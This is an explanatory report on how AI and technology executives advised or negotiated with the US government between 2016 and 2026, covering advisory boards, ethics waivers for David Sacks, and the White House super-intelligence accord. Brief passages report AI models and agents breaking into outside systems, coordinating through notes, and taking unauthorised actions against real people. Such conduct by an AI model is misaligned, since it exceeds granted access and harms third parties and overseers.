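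It is less clear whether she could advise on chip exports. A limit on selling advanced chips abroad is a particular matter because it focuses on chipmakers and their customers. Her company makes no chips, so its stake depends on the details. If it rents computing power in a country the limit would cover, the effect is direct. If she only expects fewer exports to make chips slightly cheaper at home, the connection may be too speculative to count. The limit might also hold back a foreign rival, which could be worth a great deal to her company, and this case falls between the other two. A cautious ethics officer would probably tell her not to take part without a waiver. She could still discuss trade with China in general, because that is broad policy.

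The contract is the easiest case. Her company is a party to it, so the committee exemption doesn't apply, and no sensible official would waive such a clear conflict. Even if she took no part in the decision, she could not pitch for the contract herself after her 60th day of service while it was pending in the department. If she served unpaid and had no official responsibility for the contract, she could pitch for it again from the day after she left.

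She could work on the testing rules if she resigned from the company and forfeited her units. Section 208 would then no longer apply to her old employer's interests, unless she had arranged to return, and she could help write rules for the whole industry while holding the same opinions as before. Few people would give up $4 million for 70 days of government work. Tax law offers little help with any shares she already owns, because special government employees can't postpone capital gains tax when they must sell assets to avoid a conflict, as regular officials often can.

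## AI companies on advisory councils and in private negotiations, 2016 to 2026

An advisory committee is often the easiest way for a company executive to advise the government lawfully, because an exemption from conflict-of-interest rules covers her job, though not her shares. In 2016 Ash Carter, the defence secretary, created such a committee for the technology industry, the Defense Innovation Board, and chose Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, to lead it. The other members included a Google vice-president, the chief operating officer of Instagram, a co-founder of LinkedIn, several academics and a retired admiral. They served as special government employees and had no management role.

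The Pentagon took much of the board's advice. It opened an AI centre in 2018, as the board had urged, and in February 2020 it adopted the board's five principles for the military use of AI, which require that such systems be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board also wanted the Pentagon to buy and update software continuously, as technology companies do. None of this advice steered a contract to anyone. It would have made the Pentagon a better customer for most of the companies the board's members came from, though many people with no financial interest also thought that the Pentagon bought software badly.

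The best-documented ethics dispute concerned Jeff Bezos, who was never sworn in. *How Amazon and Silicon Valley Seduced the Pentagon* (Bandler, Tsui and Burke, 2019), a ProPublica investigation, describes a plan for the defence secretary, James Mattis, to swear him in at Amazon's headquarters in August 2017. Bezos had not completed the background check for a security clearance. Roma Laster, a Pentagon employee who policed conflicts of interest, warned Mattis's chief of staff, and the department cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Amazon said officials had told the company that Bezos didn't need a clearance. The safeguard worked because a career employee was willing to displease her superiors and one of the richest men in the world, and not every committee will have an employee willing to do that.

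### The commission that had to open its meetings

In August 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which had 15 members and was again chaired by Schmidt. Four other members worked for large cloud-computing companies. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a research director at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were then competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. The commission had no say in that contract, but it advised Congress and the president on how much computing the government should buy in the future.

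The commission did most of its early work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, asked for its records and for access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019. The government argued that the commission was not an agency and so was exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. In December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it was an agency because Congress had called it an independent establishment of the federal government. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. McFadden rejected this too in June 2020, because he found nothing in the law to prevent Congress from giving one body the duties of both. The commission therefore also had to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its papers.

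The commission held its first public meeting under the ruling in July 2020, almost two years after Congress created it and about eight months before its final report. That was late, but it left time for public scrutiny. In January 2021, for example, reporters could listen to the members discuss why their draft opposed a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and critics could respond before the draft was final.

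The final report, published in March 2021, recommended that Congress double federal spending on non-military AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed a shared national supply of computing power and data for researchers, which cloud companies were well placed to provide. The report was more than a sales pitch, since members from universities and research institutes also supported it and its concern about falling behind China was common in Washington. But the proposals show how little the conflict-of-interest law restrains such a body. The criminal rule applies to decisions on a "particular matter", and a plan to spend more on AI research in general is probably too broad to count as one.

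Open meetings also didn't reveal what the members owned. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, without disclosing them publicly. It found no sign that he had broken any rule. His connection with Google was easy to look up, but his stakes in small private companies were much harder to discover, and a friendly federal policy might have helped those companies most.

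### A board that included critics

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board with 22 members, to advise on the use of AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure. Thirteen members ran companies or large divisions of companies, ten of them in technology. The technology executives included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet. The other nine members were researchers, heads of civil rights and technology policy groups, the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle and the president's science adviser. Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary, said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which kept Meta off the board.

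The board did at least include civil liberties groups. But the department created it under a law that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its rules on open meetings and balanced membership. The mix of members therefore depended on Mayorkas's judgement, and another secretary could have filled all 22 seats with chief executives.

In November 2024 the board produced a voluntary framework that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. It is hard to say whether the nine members from outside industry made it stricter, because there is no published version written by the companies alone to compare it with.

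The board lasted nine months. On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, the department ended all memberships on its advisory committees, and Trump revoked the executive order that had led to the board's creation.

### Thirteen appointments

Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology that same week, but he did not appoint its first 13 members until 25 March 2026. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted one university scientist among them, the physicist John Martinis. The other 12 came from business:

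| Business | Members |
|---|---|
| AI models and online services | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google) |
| Chips and servers | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell) |
| Databases and cloud computing | Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (both Oracle) |
| Nuclear and fusion power | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| Investment, cryptocurrency and other technology | Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam, David Friedberg |

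Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and the investor David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, became the co-chairs.

In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served on the council were university scientists and seven came from companies. Taylor found a similar mix under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. The White House said it would soon add members, up to a limit of 24. Even if professors took every remaining seat, people from business would still hold half of the 24 seats. Martinis, the one academic, used to lead Google's work on quantum hardware and later co-founded a quantum-computing company.

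The type of businessperson has changed too. Only two of the seven company members in Trump's first term were chief executives, and the other five were heads of research or chief technology officers. This matters for the argument that the government needs the companies' knowledge, because a chipmaker's head of research probably understands the next generation of chips better than its chief executive does. The chief executive knows more about the market but has a larger personal fortune that the advice could affect. A chief executive can also commit the company to something, which helps in a negotiation but not in giving advice.

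The members disagree about some things. Nvidia would like to sell more chips abroad, while a company that buys chips to train its own models might be happy to see foreign rivals go without them. But nearly everyone on the council would gain if the country built AI data centres faster. If the council recommended this, the president would hear it from people who sell the chips, the servers and possibly the electricity. None of the first 13 members had investigating accidents, organising workers or studying AI's risks as their main work.

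Members of earlier councils served unpaid as special government employees. Huang owns Nvidia stock worth tens of billions of dollars. If the new members serve on the same terms, he would need a waiver to advise on a specific limit on chip exports, but not to recommend that the country lead the world in AI.

Securities law requires some public disclosures that ethics law doesn't. Huang, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Dell and Su have to report their holdings in their own listed companies, so anyone can look them up. The holdings of an investor like Andreessen are harder to trace, because much of his money is in private start-ups and an unpaid adviser's financial report is usually confidential.

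Sacks said the council would "make policy recommendations" to ensure that America wins in AI. Two of its members had their most visible influence on AI policy that year at a lunch rather than through the council.

### The unpublished framework

Companies can influence policy without a seat on a council if officials negotiate with them directly. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to Defense One (2026), the government had dropped a more demanding version two weeks earlier after companies complained of overregulation. The signed order forbade agencies to require a licence or prior approval. It encouraged developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline. The timing suggests that the complaints worked, although officials may have had their own doubts about the dropped version.

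The order left the details to a framework, which officials spent two months developing. On 4 August they went over it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Its broad outline is known because Nolan had a source familiar with the meeting and other journalists had found out some of the terms.

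A developer can voluntarily submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The framework reportedly covers closed models (ones outsiders can't download) that are state-of-the-art and present a national security risk, but Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the tests behind the decision may be classified. During the review, the company must keep the model in a secure setting with detailed access logs, and its employees would have only limited use of the model.

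That last term would be a real burden on a company that uses its unreleased models for its own research, so the companies evidently did not get everything they might have wanted. There is a fair argument for keeping some of this secret, because a hostile government could use a published threshold for dangerous hacking ability to work out what American officials can and can't detect. But that argument doesn't explain why the public could not see the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the models, or the rules on which kinds of company are covered.

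Smaller developers had the most obvious complaint. The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This could help the companies that make them by sparing them the review, or hurt them if customers start to prefer models the government has examined. Either way, their rivals took part in the talks and most smaller developers did not. The War Production Board's orders could also favour large firms, but a small stove maker could at least read an order and appeal it.

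The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". They want very different policies, but both were annoyed that the details of this one were not public. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) noted that the process could influence how companies develop advanced AI even while many details stay confidential.

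EPIC's lawsuit would be hard to repeat for the August talks, which had no members. Congress had created the AI commission by statute, with a fixed membership and a duty to report, so a judge could tell what kind of body it was. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally doesn't apply when officials meet outsiders to exchange information or hear each one's separate opinion, and the companies could also say they were negotiating on their own behalf. Someone could still request agency records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material and trade secrets, which probably make up much of what they have.

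### The lunch at the White House

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed two documents about AI, one of which was an executive order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, only the wording changes, because the new term keeps the existing legal definition of AI. Kratsios had 60 days to write a new definition for Congress to consider, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The new definition could matter more than the name, because a legal definition can determine which companies a later law covers. The only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's followers on social media.

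The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of commitments and a page of signatures. Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems identified.

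Zuckerberg was the main author of the text. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to the previous week's state dinner for the Chinese president, where Zuckerberg talked with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg also discussed the principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support from the other guests, and Politico's sources said that he and administration officials helped shape the wording.

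The accord, like the steel prices of 1917, began as a draft by the companies it covered. The AI companies had less at stake, though, because the accord has no penalties or timetable, while steel companies had to accept the fixed prices. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice-president also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

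The accord has some merit, even though companies wrote it. Outside audits and board committees are standard ways of checking a bank or a drug company. The accord also says that companies should ensure their models do not break into other systems, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each recently disclosed that their models had done during testing. Zuckerberg was therefore writing about a problem his own company had just had, which gave him useful experience but also a reason to keep the remedy mild. A text that six rivals must all accept also tends towards what the least willing of them can tolerate. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign even this text, although Nadella and Bezos were at the lunch.

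Amodei and Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. The accord says its measures may eventually belong in "laws or regulations". If Congress considers such laws, the accord will be the obvious first draft, and lawmakers will begin by arguing over who should audit the companies' controls. Without the accord, they might have begun by asking whether a company should need permission to release a model.

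Zuckerberg and Huang were both members of the president's council, but they seem to have acted here as heads of their companies. The rules for special government employees wouldn't have stopped them, because advisers can still lobby on general policy. Lobbying law requires companies with their own lobbyists to report every quarter what they spent, which issues they raised and which agencies they contacted, but they don't have to publish their drafts. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of his time lobbying doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. The public learned who had written the accord because several people told reporters.

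The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. Such meetings carry an antitrust risk. The War Production Board had officials chair its industry committees and published summaries of their meetings, but the accord's reported terms provide for neither precaution. A shared testing standard would probably be harmless and could be very useful. An agreement not to release a certain kind of model before a set date might also make people safer, but it would look a lot like a cartel, and outsiders would want a record of the discussions.

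Five days after the lunch, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The commission enforces antitrust law, so its chairman is well placed to notice if the companies' meetings violate it. The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If all its members are officials, it can consult companies as often as it likes without opening its meetings to the public. In 2005 a federal appeals court decided, in a case about Vice-President Dick Cheney's energy task force, that outsiders make such a group an advisory committee only if they have a vote or a veto.

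### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a confidential AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, organisations that evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

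Companies and pressure groups often write bills, and members of Congress can ignore them. The staff who received this draft knew who had written it, but people outside Congress did not until Politico reported it. They might never have known if a member had introduced the text under his own name. Within days of the draft becoming public, critics found a fault that Anthropic acknowledged, which is a good argument for publishing such drafts earlier.

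The year's main documents reached the public in very different ways:

| Document | Who wrote it | Binding on companies? | When the public could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity order, June | White House, which dropped an earlier version after industry complaints | No | When Trump signed it |
| Testing framework, August | Officials, who reviewed it with companies | No | The administration did not plan to publish it |
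| Terminology order, September | White House | No | When Trump signed it |
| Accord, September | Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | No | The day the companies signed it |
| Draft bill, October | Anthropic | Only if Congress passed it | After a leak |

### What the experts see, and what officials need

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The experts mostly worried that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Asked how companies exert influence, 15 of the 17 described agenda-setting, in which companies help decide which questions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned open advocacy, ten mentioned influence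 on academic research, nine mentioned control over information, and seven mentioned influence on the media. Seven also said that officials defer to people of high status.

These figures count opinions, not cases of capture. The researchers chose people who follow AI policy closely and who may share assumptions about what companies are doing. A lobbyist might have given a different list. Still, the accord is a very clear example of agenda-setting, and it happened two years after the study came out, so nobody could have fitted their answers to it. The list also raises a problem for ethics law, which deals mostly with people who take part in decisions in which they have a stake. Setting the agenda, funding a professor or being famous doesn't count as taking part in a decision.

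*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives an example of the academic route. It examined an article by 17 authors that called for AI policy to rest on science and evidence, and found that five of the authors had ties to companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research. Another, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, had co-founded the AI start-up World Labs. Li had also sat on the Homeland Security board, where she would have counted as an academic. The authors' employers and start-ups were not secret, and the article may have been right, but an official who wanted a view from outside the industry could easily have mistaken the article for one. A simple count of the academics on a council can miss ties to industry in the same way.

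The companies reply, with good reason, that officials can't regulate systems they don't understand. The most capable models exist inside a few companies for months before anyone else sees them. An unreleased model was partly responsible when OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026. OpenAI's own researchers later explained in public how the agents had left each other notes and divided the work, which no civil servant could have done from outside the company. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work, provided the government and others take part.

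But governments can gather some of this knowledge themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests in July 2026 and recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by an Anthropic model and two by an OpenAI model. It needed the companies to give it access to the models, but its own staff wrote the tests and decided what to report.

An executive who has the relevant knowledge may not share it with the government. On the day Brockman signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems. If the report is accurate, the employees who wrote the warnings were the people who could have told the government something useful that spring, but they were unlikely to be invited to meet with officials.

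## Technology investors inside the White House, 2025 and 2026

David Sacks spent 14 months as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency before becoming co-chairman of the president's science council. As an adviser, he was a special government employee and remained a partner in Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he had co-founded in 2017. Venture capital firms buy stakes in many young companies, so Sacks had a financial interest in hundreds of companies at once, whereas an executive on loan usually has one employer.

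When Trump announced the appointment in December 2024, Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported that Sacks would have to recuse himself from matters that could affect his holdings. Recusal was never very practical, because a cryptocurrency adviser who owned cryptocurrency would have had to miss most of his own meetings. Sacks also did not want to give up Craft or work for the government full time. The White House reduced the job to suit him, according to press reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren cited in a letter for the Senate Banking Committee (2025). He said he would spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley "staying on the cutting edge". His remaining options for handling his conflicts of interest were to sell assets and to get a waiver, and he did both.

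### The cryptocurrency waiver

David Warrington, the White House counsel, set out the terms in a memo of 5 March 2025. Sacks and Craft had sold more than $200 million of investments in digital assets, of which at least $85 million belonged to Sacks. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) lists Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana among the holdings, along with shares in two trading companies and stakes in specialist funds. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), Sacks had also begun to sell his interests in about 90 other venture funds because they might later invest in digital assets.

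In early March Trump announced that a national reserve would include certain cryptocurrencies, including Solana, and critics accused Sacks of boosting his own portfolio. Sacks replied that he had sold all his cryptocurrency before the administration took office. If so, he could not have profited from a higher Solana price, and his defense did not depend on anyone trusting his motives.

But Sacks kept stakes in some private companies whose shares are hard to sell. BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients, made up about 2.5 per cent of his assets, and the software developer Lightning Labs another 1.1 per cent. Warrington put all such stakes together at under 3.8 per cent of Sacks's investment assets. He concluded that they were not substantial enough to be likely to affect Sacks's work, which is the test for this kind of waiver.

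The stake looks larger in dollars. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, estimates Sacks's net worth at $2 billion. If his investment assets were worth about that much, 3.8 per cent of them would be $76 million, compared with the $50,000 limit on the ordinary exemption for small holdings of listed shares.

A test based on percentages lets the richest advisers keep the largest stakes. The same reasoning would let an official with $5 million keep only $190,000. This makes some sense, since $76 million probably matters less to a billionaire than $4 million does to someone whose whole fortune is $5 million, but people who have made $2 billion usually still want to make more.

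The percentage also doesn't show how much a venture investor hopes to gain. If those stakes rose tenfold, as stakes in successful start-ups sometimes do, $76 million would become $760 million, or more than a quarter of Sacks's enlarged fortune. Favorable regulation could help a young cryptocurrency company grow that fast, and Sacks chaired the president's working group on cryptocurrency.

The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar* quotes Warrington as waiving conflicts over "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for the whole industry. The waiver therefore allowed Sacks to help shape a law on digital currencies, but not to work on a licence application by BitGo, for example. Congress drew roughly the same line in 1917, as did Nelson in 1942, and in each case advisers could still shape industry-wide rules that affected their own business interests.

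The Office of Government Ethics, the agency that interprets these rules, offered little protection. The White House had to consult it, but Warrington noted that the White House made the final decision. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the waiver. By May its acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also Trump's trade representative and so was supposed to review his own administration's waivers.

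Warren asked Greer whether the office had supported the waiver. Sacks said later that it had approved both his waivers. Those accounts could both be honest, because people easily confuse being consulted, raising no objection and approving. The office's advice was not public, and neither was the financial report on which Warrington based his percentages.

### The AI waiver

The White House posted a second waiver, for AI, on Friday 13 June 2025. Accounts differ on when it took effect. Loizos (2025), in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, dates it to June, while others say the White House issued it in March. Sacks's lawyers later denied that he had gone without an AI ethics letter for a period, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* (2025). The White House most likely signed the waiver in March and published it in June,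 but the "letter" the lawyers mentioned may not have been the waiver.

The date matters because a waiver covers only work done after an official receives it. In May 2025 the administration scrapped a Biden-era rule on exports of AI chips and announced a large chip deal with the United Arab Emirates. The New York Times reported that Sacks was involved in the deal. A March waiver would have covered that work, but if he received the waiver in June, he would have had to stay out of any particular matter that affected companies he still held until then. In either case, outsiders could not read the terms until after those decisions had been made.

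The reasoning seems to have depended on which holdings he gave up. Axios reported that he was selling his stakes in developers of the main AI models and in companies that run the largest data centres, such as xAI and Meta. He also gave up his stake in Amazon. These companies had the most obvious interest in rules on advanced models and chips. He kept mostly stakes in a large number of smaller companies, and the effect of a given AI policy on any one of them is harder to predict.

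That argument works quite well for a single company but much less well for hundreds. A policy that made AI cheaper to build and use might slightly raise the value of nearly everything Craft owned. Each company's gain would look unimportant, but Craft's business depends on the total.

### Counting the companies

On 30 November 2025 the New York Times published the results of a five-month investigation by five reporters. They went through David Sacks's investments, most of them made through Craft, and counted 708 in technology, 449 of which they tied to AI. TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest ‘Hit Piece’ a ‘Willful Misunderstanding’* reports the figures and the reply from Sacks's lawyers.

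The count shows how broad his interests were, but not how much they were worth. His public ethics filings gave no values for the stakes he kept or dates for the assets he sold. A company worth billions and a nearly worthless one each count once. "Tied to AI" is also a loose category, since most software start-ups now use AI somewhere in their products. If only a tenth of the 449 depended heavily on AI policy, that would be far fewer than the headline number suggests, but still about 45 companies, which is plenty for a conflict of interest.

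The lawyers said the Times had misunderstood a status that Congress created to bring private experts into government. They said that Sacks had made the necessary disclosures, sold what his ethics agreements required him to sell within the time allowed, and had no influence on government purchasing. They also objected to a suggestion that Sacks was improperly close to Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Times had removed a reference to a dinner between the two men that never took place. A spokesperson for the paper said it remained confident in its reporting.

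Most of this rebuttal is about whether Sacks followed the rules, and the lawyers may well be right that he did. The Times's more interesting charge was that he pushed for policies that could bring chipmakers such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales abroad. He could have done that lawfully and sincerely, but it would also have pleased many of the people he had worked and invested with for years.

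Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist at Washington University in St. Louis, blamed the White House lawyers. She called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis, and compared them to a presidential pardon given in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

The comparison with a pardon is a little unfair, because every valid waiver permits something that would otherwise be a crime, and special government employees often receive them. Her complaint about the analysis is stronger, because Congress wrote this waiver for interests too small to matter, and the White House used it for Sacks while he was advising on two entire industries and his firm was investing in both. The lawyers who granted the waivers worked for the president who wanted Sacks in the job, though an independent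 ethics office might have reached the same conclusion.

### Could the government have had the expertise without the conflict?

Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, offered the best-known defence of Sacks. She asked whether readers would want AI policy shaped by an experienced investor or by someone like Orrin Hatch, the senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook made money. One of Sacks's billionaire supporters told her, "No conflict, no interest." She conceded that Sacks and his friends would benefit if he did his job well, but thought this "probably a small price to pay".

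Few people would choose Hatch, but the government had more than two candidates. It could have looked for a retired investor or asked Sacks to leave Craft. Sacks told Shontell that business gives people experience they can't get at a university or think tank. He is probably right, but people keep that experience after they sell their shares. Nelson's 1942 defence of the dollar-a-year men had the same weakness.

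Sacks had one argument for continuing to work as an investor that Nelson's executives could not make as easily for keeping their own business ties. AI changes so fast that an investor who stopped meeting founders might be out of date within a year, so working half the week in Silicon Valley could have made his advice better. But his government work could also have helped his investing. A partner who knows which chip exports the government will soon allow has an advantage over every other investor, even if he tells his colleagues nothing, because he can use that knowledge to turn down the wrong deals. None of the published criticism shows that Sacks did this, and it would be almost impossible to detect.

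He also argued that the job had cost him money, because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments to take it. It very likely did, since he could not defer the tax on these sales and early stakes in AI companies were good investments in 2025. How much it cost him depends on when he sold and how prices moved afterwards. Even a large loss would not remove the conflict of interest over what he kept, but the likely loss makes it hard to believe that he took the job mainly to get rich.

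Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, told NPR that Sacks's conflicts were not the main issue for him. "My bigger problem is his judgment," he said. Bannon thought Sacks cared about the industry's dominance and ignored public safety. In December 2025 Sacks had just helped shape an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent months lobbying for the measure.

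Bannon was describing an industry outlook, much as the Truman Committee had. Sacks might have supported the same order even if he had sold every share he owned, since many people with no money in AI also think that 50 sets of state rules would be a mess. Neither waiver could have addressed that outlook, but a second adviser with a different background and equal access to the president might have.

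### How many days did he work?

In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks for a list of the days he had worked, because they suspected he had passed the 130-day limit. In their letter, published by Warren's office, they counted from the inauguration on 20 January. He would have reached his 130th day on 29 May if he had worked every day, or on 25 July if he had worked only on business days, excluding public holidays.

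Craft replied that Sacks split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The White House added that only days when he did his government job counted. Both points are reasonable, though limited, and nobody claimed that he worked for the government every day.

Working half of every five-day week for 52 weeks comes to exactly 130 days, though. Holidays would have given Sacks a few days to spare, but part of a day counts as a whole one, apart from trivial tasks. If he took one real government call from California each week, he would have gone over the limit by dozens of days. The members of Congress therefore asked specifically about meetings and emails outside Washington.

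Going over the limit would not automatically have broken the law, because the limit applies to the agency's estimate at the start of the year. But the White House would have had to make a new estimate in early 2026, when it would have known how much he had actually worked.

Sacks left the post on 26 March 2026. He told Bloomberg that he had "used up" his time, according to DL News. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official confirmed his departure, and adds that he had not served the days consecutively. Sacks had been in the job for about 61 weeks, so 130 days in total would mean just over two days a week. That seems low for someone who, according to Bose of Reuters, oversaw looser limits on chip exports to China as well as the cryptocurrency work. If he meant 130 days within the last 365, he averaged two and a half days a week over that year, in addition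 to any days he worked before late March 2025. A published list of the dates he worked would have settled the dispute.

### Elon Musk and the four lieutenant colonels

Elon Musk had the same legal status as Sacks when he led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut staff and spending across the government in early 2025. He also ran Tesla and SpaceX. Federal agencies regulate both companies, and SpaceX is a major government contractor.

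The White House said that Musk would identify his own conflicts and excuse himself from them. When a reporter asked him about this in the Oval Office that February, in an exchange broadcast by Democracy Now!, he said that his team's actions were public and that people would speak up if they saw a conflict. But his financial report was confidential, so the public could not use it to find conflicts. Sacks at least had to get written permission, which included figures that a senator could question.

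Recusal was also poorly suited to Musk's work. He could have stayed out of every decision about a SpaceX contract and still recommended cuts at an agency that investigates cars or rockets. An agency that loses its investigators will probably look less closely at all the companies it regulates, including his.

Democratic staff on a Senate investigations subcommittee estimated in April 2025 that Musk and his companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential federal liability when Trump took office. That gave Musk a motive to use his position to escape liability, but the estimate doesn't show that he did.

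Bellan (2025), in *How Silicon Valley’s influence in Washington benefits the tech elite*, counted over three dozen people with ties to Musk, Thiel, Andreessen or Luckey who had taken jobs in federal agencies. Companies linked to the four men had received contracts worth about $6 billion. Like the Truman Committee's figure for the 66 firms, this total does not show how much of the work was won through connections. SpaceX has few rivals in launching large satellites, so it would have won much of this work without friends in government.

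Musk left at the end of May 2025, almost exactly when the senators' first method of counting would have had Sacks leave.

On 13 June 2025, the day the White House posted Sacks's AI waiver, the Army swore in four technologists as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI and was advising another developer, Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, was to advise the Army on technology for about 120 hours a year.

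Federal law treats a reserve officer as a special government employee while he is on active duty solely for training. An officer who volunteers for more than 130 days of extended active duty counts as a regular official. Because the four had so few hours to serve, they could keep their jobs and company pay.

The Army said they would not work on projects that could benefit their employers or pass information to those companies. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. An agreement of that size takes much longer than three days to negotiate, so Weil's new rank can hardly explain it, although the timing looked bad.

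The promise protects the Army from an officer who would choose his own company's product, but it helps less when he gives general advice. Palantir sells software to the Army, so Sankar's company could benefit if the Army bought more commercial software, even if he never discussed a particular purchase. The Defense Innovation Board had posed the same problem since 2016. Detachment 201 was probably the least worrying of these arrangements, because it involved fewer people and less time than the White House appointments, and none of the four ran a national policy.

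### The White House retreats

Sacks kept some influence after his departure. He said that as co-chairman of the science council he could make recommendations on a wider range of technology than before, and he planned to keep promoting the AI policy framework that Trump had released the previous week. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser who had helped shape Trump's AI plans, left at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

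On 4 October 2026, Trump gave the AI portfolio to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a lawyer who had once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission. Duster (2026) reported in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Clayton would lead the Super Intelligence Force.

Clayton's main job is a regular, full-time position that requires Senate confirmation. He has to publish his finances and cannot take a salary from a company for his government work, which avoids the worst problems of the Sacks arrangement. But he is much less of a technologist than Sacks and also has to run the intelligence agencies, so he will have to rely on other people to explain AI to him. If most of them come from AI companies, the industry's outlook could still reach the president.

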